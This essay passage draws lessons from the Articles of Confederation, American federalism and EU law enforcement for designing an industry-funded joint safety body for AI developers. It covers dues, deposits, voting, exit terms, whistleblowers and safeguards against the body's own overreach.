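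Dougherty argues that paying often brought a state benefits it didn't have to share. An army camped nearby protected the state's own farms and bought food from them. If that was worth another $80 to the state in the example, it would get back $103 for its $100 and would choose to pay. A state whose citizens held federal bonds also had a reason to contribute, since some of the money came back to them as interest. Using data on troop movements and ownership of federal debt, he found that states were more likely to fill their quotas when the army was close or their citizens held more of the debt.

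These results may reflect both patriotism and fear, since the enemy was usually close when the army was. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) found that self-interest explained how many soldiers the states supplied better than duty did, though not perfectly. Hamilton was wrong if he meant that states would ignore a request that carried no penalty, but they seem to have complied mostly when the request also helped them.

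Economists still disagree about how badly the system worked. Russell Sobel denied that the states had a collective action problem. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that the test is whether the union got less than it should have of what all the states needed. By that test, the fact that soldiers starved matters more than the total the states paid.

*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation? It Just Ain't So!* argues instead that Congress's difficulty in raising money was a benefit. A centre that has to ask its members for money can't easily spend it on things they don't want. A developer that fears a cartel might likewise prefer a joint body that has to justify its budget every year. But inspectors who depend on that budget would have reason to be lenient with the members.

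### Whether penalizing a member requires force

In 1780 New York proposed that Congress use the army against states that did not meet their quotas. The next year a committee that included James Madison drafted an amendment to permit this. Congress never got the power, so the Articles do not show directly what would have happened. Hamilton expected a civil war, because several states would usually be behind at once and would defend one another. He noted that earlier confederations had rarely used force except against their weaker members.

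A central body can penalize a member without courts or armies by withholding something the member wants, an option Hamilton overlooked. The European Coal and Steel Community, for example, could hold back money from governments. Congress had very little to withhold. When its army protected a state that had paid its quota, it also protected the neighbour that hadn't.

### Whether members comply only when it suits them

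Dougherty's findings support this premise best, but they undermine the conclusion Hamilton drew from it. If states pay when they gain locally, a confederation can survive as long as enough of them gain.

The local gains that give states a reason to pay can shift. Grubb estimates that Congress put about $10 million of its paper money into New England in the first year of the war. From then until late 1779, it put about $190 million into the middle states, where most of the fighting was, and almost nothing into the South. Quotas still followed population, so southern states owed Congress far more than they received. Grubb suggests that this weakened their commitment to the union. When peace came and the army disbanded, every state lost one of its main local reasons to pay.

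### Whether neglect spreads

Two politicians of the time agreed with Hamilton that one state's failure to pay led others to stop paying. Dougherty quotes Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut complaining that states which had paid at first became "equally remiss" when they saw they were carrying the whole burden. Edmund Randolph of Virginia described other states' likely failure to pay as a "pretext" for not paying.

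Ellsworth and Randolph were describing different problems. Ellsworth's states would have kept paying if others had, as in an assurance game. Randolph's states didn't want to pay and were glad of an excuse, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the others had paid would have reassured the first kind of state but made no difference to the second. The fall in payments after the war doesn't show which kind was more common, because the danger had passed and states would probably have paid less even if their neighbours had kept paying.

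New Jersey differed from the other cases because it stopped paying Congress in order to put pressure on one state that was blocking a reform. This is a form of issue linkage, but it hurt Congress, which wanted the same reform.

### What carries over to AI developers

A joint body funded mostly by industry, as Hassabis proposed, could easily have Congress's money problems. If members could pay late without a penalty, the body might run short of testers just when several new models arrived. Dougherty's findings suggest that members would pay more readily for services they use themselves, such as warnings about attacks, than for inspections of their own work. Members could avoid both problems by paying a year in advance into a single budget for warnings and inspections.

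The body could divide its costs according to each developer's revenue from AI. Charging for the danger each developer's models create might seem fairer, but developers could argue about that endlessly, while accountants can check revenue. The Articles of Confederation divided costs among the states by the value of their land, which Congress was unable to measure.

Vetoes would probably do even more harm. If every member must agree before a joint body can revise its tests, the member with the most to lose can block the revision. Any member that does so might have a respectable reason, as Rhode Island did. The body could let a large majority revise the tests and require unanimity only for new powers. It should also count votes only from members that take part, so that no member can block a decision by staying away.

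Existing arrangements mostly direct requests to the company as a whole. Signatories to the White House Accord are each asked to set up their own controls, much as Congress asked each state legislature to collect its own taxes. Managers then decide which team does the work, how many people it gets and what happens if it falls behind. They can act evasively, in Hamilton's sense, by giving the task to three people who are already busy. Outsiders may be unable to distinguish this from an honest effort that is going slowly.

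### Where companies differ from states

A private joint body can do more than advise its members without resorting to force, because it can sue them. Hamilton, who thought that courts could penalize only individuals, left this option out of his argument. Courts treat a company as a single legal person, which they can order to pay its debts, and they can have its property seized if it refuses. If a developer owed a joint body $20 million in dues, the body could sue for the money, which Congress could not realistically do to Virginia.

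This penalty has limits. Courts are more willing to make a company pay money than to supervise complicated work, such as testing a model properly. They may also refuse to enforce large contract fines, or an agreement that breaks competition law. A lawsuit can easily take longer than an AI model stays in use.

Unlike the states under the Articles of Confederation, companies can be bought, which makes them less reliable members in one respect. If an outsider bought a member of a joint body, the member's contract would normally survive, but the new owner could move its researchers and models into another company that isn't bound by the contract. Members should therefore agree that the rules continue to apply to their models under any new owner.

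A company can also fail. When a state fell behind on its payments, Congress could carry the debt forward and ask again the next year, because the state would still exist. A bankrupt developer may never pay, and American bankruptcy law generally lets it abandon contracts it hasn't finished carrying out. Its creditors will want to sell its valuable assets, including its model weights, and the highest bidder may not be a member. The body could ask members to agree in advance that such a sale needs its approval, but a bankruptcy court might not enforce that agreement.

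State legislatures answered to voters, who would have to pay the taxes needed to meet the state's quota. Companies answer to shareholders, who also bear much of the cost when a developer delays a model and so may press its managers to do less for safety. But American law gives directors wide discretion to spend money on safety if they believe this serves the company in the long run. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also consider the public interest. A large investor can even push for more safety, by demanding that a developer follow rules when breaking them could lead to lawsuits or harsh regulation.

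Some investors also own parts of several competitors. Google and Amazon each have a stake in Anthropic and also develop their own models. If Google lost customers to Anthropic because of a common safety rule, it would recover a little of the loss as a shareholder. No American state could own part of another, so Rhode Island had no similar way to offset losses when a national import duty threatened its trade.

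## Federations and the European Union: a centre that acts inside its members

The US Constitution of 1787 got around the weakness Hamilton complained about. Congress still couldn't easily punish a state that ignored it, but it seldom had to ask the states for anything, because it could tax people directly, pass laws that bound them and take them to federal courts.

### What the Constitution changed

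In July 1789 the new Congress put duties on imports. Under the Articles of Confederation, one state's refusal had twice blocked such duties. Federal officers now collected the money at the ports, without a vote in thirteen state legislatures. By the end of 1791 the duties had brought in about $4.4 million, whereas the states had paid only $422,000 towards Congress's request for 1782. The comparison overstates the Constitution's effect, since 1782 was a war year and trade had recovered by 1789.

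The Constitution also made federal law supreme over state law, but only within the powers it listed, such as taxing, regulating trade between states and raising an army. State judges had to apply a valid federal law even if their own legislature had passed a conflicting one. If they refused, the losing party could appeal to the US Supreme Court. A merchant could therefore defeat an unlawful state tax in court without Congress acting against the state.

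Defiance by individuals was much easier to deal with than defiance by a state. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal tax on whiskey. President Washington raised about 13,000 militiamen, some from Pennsylvania, and the rebellion collapsed. The federal government prosecuted a few rebels and had no dispute with Pennsylvania.

The founders also gave up the rule that every state had to agree. The Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, and it applied only to states that had ratified. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, ratifying it after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. A joint body could likewise start with willing developers, but its members might break competition law if they jointly refused to deal with the others.

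### South Carolina's defiance

States could still defect. South Carolina's planters exported cotton and bought manufactured goods, so they resented tariffs that protected northern factories. In November 1832 a state convention declared the federal tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void in South Carolina from February 1833. It required state officials to swear to uphold the decision, barred appeals to the Supreme Court and threatened secession if the federal government used force.

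President Andrew Jackson rejected this doctrine, known as nullification. In March 1833 Congress passed the Force Act, which let him move customs houses onto ships or into forts, demand duties in cash and use troops if necessary. Under the Articles of Confederation, South Carolina could have defected by doing nothing. Now it would have had to take the harder step of stopping federal officers from doing their jobs, and no other state joined it.

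Congress also agreed to lower the tariffs gradually until 1842, and South Carolina withdrew its nullification of them. It is hard to say whether the threat or the concession mattered more. The state failed to establish a right to ignore federal law, but its attempt won a substantial concession on tariffs.

De Figueiredo and Weingast argue in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997 draft, published 2005) that nullification would have brought back free riding by letting each state veto national laws within its borders. They attribute the later calm largely to a settlement under Jackson, in which the national government left most economic matters alone. This reassured white Southerners that it wouldn't interfere with slavery. The settlement protected the members' governments from the centre at the expense of the people those governments enslaved, and it lasted only a generation before eleven states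 seceded.

### Why members form a federation

The political scientist William Riker defined federalism by three features: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level can act on its own in at least one area, and there is some guarantee of that autonomy (quoted in Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, *Designing Federalism*, 2004).

Riker explained federations as bargains between politicians. Those who propose the union want to control more territory without conquering it, usually to meet a military threat or prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept give up some independence because they want the same protection or a share of the gains. Riker considered both motives necessary, so economic benefits alone wouldn't produce a federation.

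Riker predicted that Europe's economic union would not become a federation unless a significant threat appeared. Wikisum's *Riker*, an unsigned set of student notes, calls this "flat wrong" because European integration went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed. That judgement is too quick, because whether the prediction failed depends on whether the European Union counts as a federation, and it still has no army of its own and no general power to tax.

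Riker's theory suggests that AI developers would accept a strong joint body only if they faced a danger none of them could handle alone, such as a catastrophe that led governments to shut down the whole industry. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened them into talks but hasn't yet produced a body with strong powers.

A bargain also has to outlast the danger that produced it. Filippov and colleagues warn that constitutional clauses can't guarantee their own enforcement, and that they become "parchment barriers" unless politicians have their own reasons to follow them.

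### Keeping both the members and the centre in line

De Figueiredo and Weingast see two dangers in any federation. The members may leave the work to one another, and a centre strong enough to stop them may exploit them. In their model, each member pays 1 to the centre in every period. The centre spends x on the member and keeps the rest. Each unit spent is worth θ to the member, where θ is more than 1 because, for example, one common army protects better than thirteen small ones.

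If a member doesn't pay, there is a probability q that this comes to light, and the centre then fines it f. Paying is worthwhile if

qf ≥ 1,

which means that the expected fine is at least as large as the payment the member would save.

The centre could cheat by keeping everything. It would gain x from each member once, but the members would then leave, and it would lose the 1 − x it used to keep from each of them in every later period. If its discount factor is δ, it does better to behave as long as x ≤ δ. A member does better to stay as long as θx ≥ 1. The union can therefore last if

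1/θ ≤ x ≤ δ.

With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.9, the centre can spend between 0.67 and 0.9 of each payment. At 0.67 members only break even, while at 0.9 each gets back 1.35 for every 1 it pays. De Figueiredo and Weingast show that members can secure the higher return if they agree in advance on what would make them all leave.

Suppose a centre with five members spends 0.9 of each payment and starts fining one honest member 0.2 per period. The victim still gains 0.15 from membership, so it won't leave on its own. If the other four do nothing, the centre earns an extra 0.2 per period. If all five threaten to leave, the centre risks losing the total of 0.5 per period it keeps from their payments, and the fine is no longer worthwhile. A constitution helps by stating beforehand which acts the members should treat as overreach.

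De Figueiredo and Weingast give an example from China. After the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take back financial powers from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, and so many other governors supported him that Li gave up. Li could probably have overruled one governor acting alone much more easily.

The model doesn't account for competition among members, which matters for AI developers. If the centre wrongly fined one of five developers, the other four might welcome it, because some of that developer's customers would move to them. A joint body therefore can't rely on its members to defend one another, and a developer needs a route of appeal that doesn't depend on its rivals' support.

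### Several imperfect safeguards

Bednar (2008), in *Constituting the Robust Federation*, also starts from the temptation of governments to exploit their union. She argues that no single safeguard can prevent this but that several can make up for one another's weaknesses. Her earlier article, Bednar's *Valuing Exit Options* (2006), describes five safeguards:

- The structure of government divides authority, so that one institution can block another.
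- Voters can remove politicians who overstep their powers.
- Courts can review whether a government has kept to the constitution.
- National parties link politicians at both levels, so a state politician who needs the party's help has a reason not to damage the union.
- Other governments can retaliate by breaking the rules themselves.

The first four safeguards can target the offender with little harm to anyone else, but they are too mild to deter a serious breach. Retaliation can be severe, but it also hurts the governments that carry it out and can escalate, so they won't use it over minor breaches. A union needs the mild safeguards for everyday disputes and the threat of retaliation for breaches that the mild ones can't stop.

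Even a well-designed union will have some cheating. In Bednar's model, small deviations are almost impossible to detect, and members do better to tolerate a few than to punish often enough to eliminate them.

Adding safeguards also makes wrongful punishment more likely, as Bednar explains in *Redundancy* (2008). Suppose three safeguards each miss half of all serious breaches. If their mistakes are independent, only one serious breach in eight will escape all three. But if each safeguard wrongly punishes an honest member 5% of the time, an honest member will be wrongly punished at least once 14% of the time. Members who are wrongly punished too often will start to consider leaving. A joint body with an auditor, a whistleblower line and reports from rivals should therefore use all three to open investigations but let only one panel impose penalties.

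### How European law reaches inside states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) notes that many would count the European Union as a confederation, although it has several elements typical of federations. The EU's 27 member states can leave, and they still collect most taxes and command the armies and police. But EU law can bind people and firms directly, and national courts apply it.

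The EU owes much of this power to two court cases. The Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8% instead of the earlier 3%. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, prohibited such increases. The Dutch government argued that a private company couldn't rely on a treaty between states. In 1963 the European Court of Justice ruled that the company could, under a principle lawyers call direct effect, because the prohibition was clear and unconditional.

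A government that broke such a rule now risked a legal challenge from any company it had overcharged. The Court observed that people protecting their own rights would supervise governments effectively, in addition to supervision by the European Commission, the Community's executive. This cost the Commission nothing and involved people who knew about breaches because they had paid the unlawful charges.

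In 1964 the Court ruled that a state couldn't override European law by passing a later law of its own, a principle known as primacy. The case arose after an Italian lawyer, Flaminio Costa, refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalization of the power companies.

Direct effect and primacy work because national judges accept them and governments usually obey their own judges. A government that has ignored a foreign court for years may find it much harder to ignore one of its own. But in 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a European ruling on central bank bond purchases, and the next year Poland's constitutional tribunal rejected parts of EU law.

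### Making states pay

Until 1993 the European Court could only declare that a state had broken the law. Since then it has also been able to fine a state that ignores its judgment. It first did so in 2000, ordering Greece to pay €20,000 for each day it failed to deal with a waste dump in Crete.

The EU can also collect from a state that refuses to pay. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint. Poland kept mining, so the Court ordered it to pay €500,000 a day. Poland refused, and the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from money the EU owed it. The EU's General Court upheld the deductions in 2024.

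The deductions collected the money because the Commission already held funds that Poland wanted, but they were less successful at changing Poland's conduct. The mine stayed open, and the dispute ended when Poland settled with the Czech government. A joint body that took deposits from its members could also collect its fines, but a developer might decide that breaking the rules was worth the fine.

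### The failure of November 2003

European enforcement has been much weaker when governments decide whether to penalize one another. Countries that use the euro promised to keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of national income. Germany had pressed for strict rules in the 1990s because it feared that other governments would borrow too much. In 2003 both Germany and France exceeded the limit for the second year in a row.

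The Commission asked the finance ministers to order France and Germany to tighten their budgets, a step that would have brought them closer to penalties. On 25 November its proposals failed to get the two-thirds majority they needed. Neither government could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers then suspended the procedure and accepted the two governments' promises to do better.

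The Commission took the ministers to court and won only in part. In July 2004 the European Court annulled the suspension because ministers couldn't replace the treaty's procedure with their own. But it accepted that they could vote against the Commission's proposals, and it would not treat the failed vote as a decision it could annul. The ruling didn't lead to any government being punished, and the next year governments loosened the deficit rules.

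In 2011 the EU changed its voting rules so that some penalties take effect unless a large majority of governments rejects them. This made it harder for big states to block a penalty, but the Commission could still choose not to seek one. When Spain and Portugal faced fines in 2016, the Commission recommended reducing them to zero.

The failure of 2003 happened because members with the same problem judged one another. If OpenAI and Google had both skipped a test, each would have a reason to be lenient with the other. A joint body should therefore exclude a member from voting on any case that raises the same issue as its own, or leave such cases to an independent panel. The panel would also need protection from pressure, since a large member that can't vote may still threaten to leave.

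### When members can leave

The US Constitution contains no procedure for a state to leave the Union. The Southern states tried to secede, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

The EU allows exit but makes it slow. Under Article 50 of its main treaty, a state that intends to leave gives notice and then negotiates the terms. If they reach no agreement, its membership ends after two years unless it and every other member government agree to an extension. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after several extensions. Until then it had to follow EU law and pay its contributions, and it agreed to pay its share of commitments the EU had made while it was a member.

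Britain remained liable for breaches it committed before leaving the EU. In 2022, two years after it left, the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain had failed to collect enough duty on cheap Chinese clothes and shoes while it was a member. Britain paid the EU more than £2 billion.

Easy exit can weaken a union even if nobody leaves. Bednar points out that a member compares leaving with the value of membership when punishment begins, which is when membership is worth least. Suppose membership is worth 100 in normal times but only 60 at the start of a punishment. A member that would get 40 outside will accept the punishment, but one that would get 70 will leave, even though membership was worth more to it the day before. To keep that member, the others would have to soften the punishment until membership was worth at least 70 when it began. But milder punishment leads to more cheating,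 which makes the union less valuable to everyone, and the union fails if they can't soften the punishment enough.

Bednar concludes that members who gain from a union should make the loss from leaving as large as possible. But in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, with the earlier values of θ and δ, a member that would lose 2 by leaving will stay even if it gets back only 0.8 for each 1 it pays. A large exit loss helps the centre punish cheats but also lets it exploit honest members. In Bednar's model, the central government may break the rules like any other member, but it has no special power to fine the others or keep their money. Her advice therefore suits a trustworthy body better than a new one controlled by three of its members.

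A joint body could let members leave on six months' notice but keep them bound by its rules until the notice expired. The body would hold their deposits until it had completed any investigations, and they would still owe fines for breaches committed before they left. A developer could then leave a body that had become abusive, but it could not escape a penalty by resigning. Even with these terms, the market leader would be the hardest member to keep.

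### Reaching the people inside a developer

A joint body would depend less on a developer's management if it could deal directly with the people who run tests and approve releases. Members could create several such arrangements by contract.

Each developer could name an executive who must personally certify that a model has passed its tests. If the certificate proved false, the body could refuse to accept that person's signature again. This would give one manager a reason to ask awkward questions before a release, when everyone else may be in a hurry. The developer would have to promise not to dismiss the executive for refusing to sign, and to tell the body if it replaced them. Only a state could add personal fines or prison. Under American law, chief executives who knowingly certify false financial reports have risked both since 2002.

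Whistleblowers could help enforce a joint body's rules, as importers helped enforce European law. Members could promise that their confidentiality agreements won't stop employees from reporting breaches to the body, and word the promise so that an employee punished for reporting could sue to enforce it. As with direct effect, the commitment would have to be clear, because an engineer could show that testers had received the wrong model but would struggle to prove that testing was not "adequate". California's SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to public authorities or their managers, but it doesn't obviously protect reports to a private body.

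If the joint body assigned and paid the embedded evaluators, they could also report directly to it instead of to the company that admitted them. Members can agree to this by contract, but a member could still deny the evaluators access and accept the penalty. Only a state could force the member to give them access or compel its staff to testify.

Deposits would give the body money to withhold, as the EU had with Poland. A law could require every frontier developer to pay a deposit and make clear that the body may keep it.

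| Device | What members can do by contract | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Named officers | Require personal certificates; reject future ones from a dishonest officer | Personal fines, prison or a ban from the industry |
| Protected whistleblowers | Allow reports to the body; let employees sue over retaliation | Protection at developers that never joined |
| Evaluators who report outward | Let the body appoint them and receive their findings | Entry by force and compulsory testimony |
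| Deposits held in advance | Give up money after a panel finds a breach | Compulsory deposits and certainty that courts will allow forfeiture |
| Control over releases | Promise to wait for the body's approval | Making an unapproved release illegal |

A developer could also adopt the joint body's rules as internal rules that override a manager's order to release a model. This would imitate the primacy of EU law, but the company's board could normally repeal the rules. To prevent that, the company could give an outside trustee a special share with a veto over repeal. Few boards would agree to such a veto unless their rivals did the same.

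These arrangements would help most with quiet defection, such as delay or weak effort, because people inside the company would see it. They would be less useful against a developer whose board openly decided to break the rules. The company would release the model even though the named officer refused to sign and the evaluators objected.

### Overreach and the founders' advantage

A body with inspectors, deposits and informants inside every major AI company could do a lot of harm. It could demand trade secrets it doesn't need, or treat every unfamiliar testing method as a breach. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled it, they could also design tests around their own products and make later members pay to adapt.

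Founders can keep an advantage for centuries. In 1787 the small states won an equal vote in the Senate, and under the Constitution no state can lose this equality without its own consent. Wyoming now has as many senators as California, which has more than sixty times its population. The founders of an AI body might similarly give themselves permanent seats while they are the three leading developers, and keep those seats after newer companies overtake them.

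The original American states kept no extra votes for themselves when they admitted new ones, so Ohio got the same two senators as Virginia. A joint safety body could likewise admit every qualified developer on the same terms and let the founders' seats expire after, say, three years.

Federal theory suggests several other protections, which would be more effective together. The agreement should list the body's powers and leave everything else to the members. One group should write the tests and another should decide whether members passed them, so that nobody can invent a rule to catch a particular company. The panel that judges members should also be able to cancel the body's decisions. The body should publish the reasons for its decisions, so that customers, employees and governments can provide some of the scrutiny that voters provide in a federation.

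Members could also agree on what would justify acting against the body. For example, if it fined a developer without a hearing, or ignored the panel's decision, all the members could stop paying their dues until it complied. They should agree on this before anyone has been fined, because afterwards the fined developer's rivals may prefer to keep quiet.

These safeguards protect members better than they protect everyone else. The states that settled the nullification crisis restrained their central government, but they did nothing for the people whom Southern states enslaved. The members of an AI body might likewise be content with a rule that kept out a new competitor or raised prices for customers, and would then have no reason to veto it, appeal against it or leave. Outsiders would need seats on the body, or a court or regulator to which they could complain.
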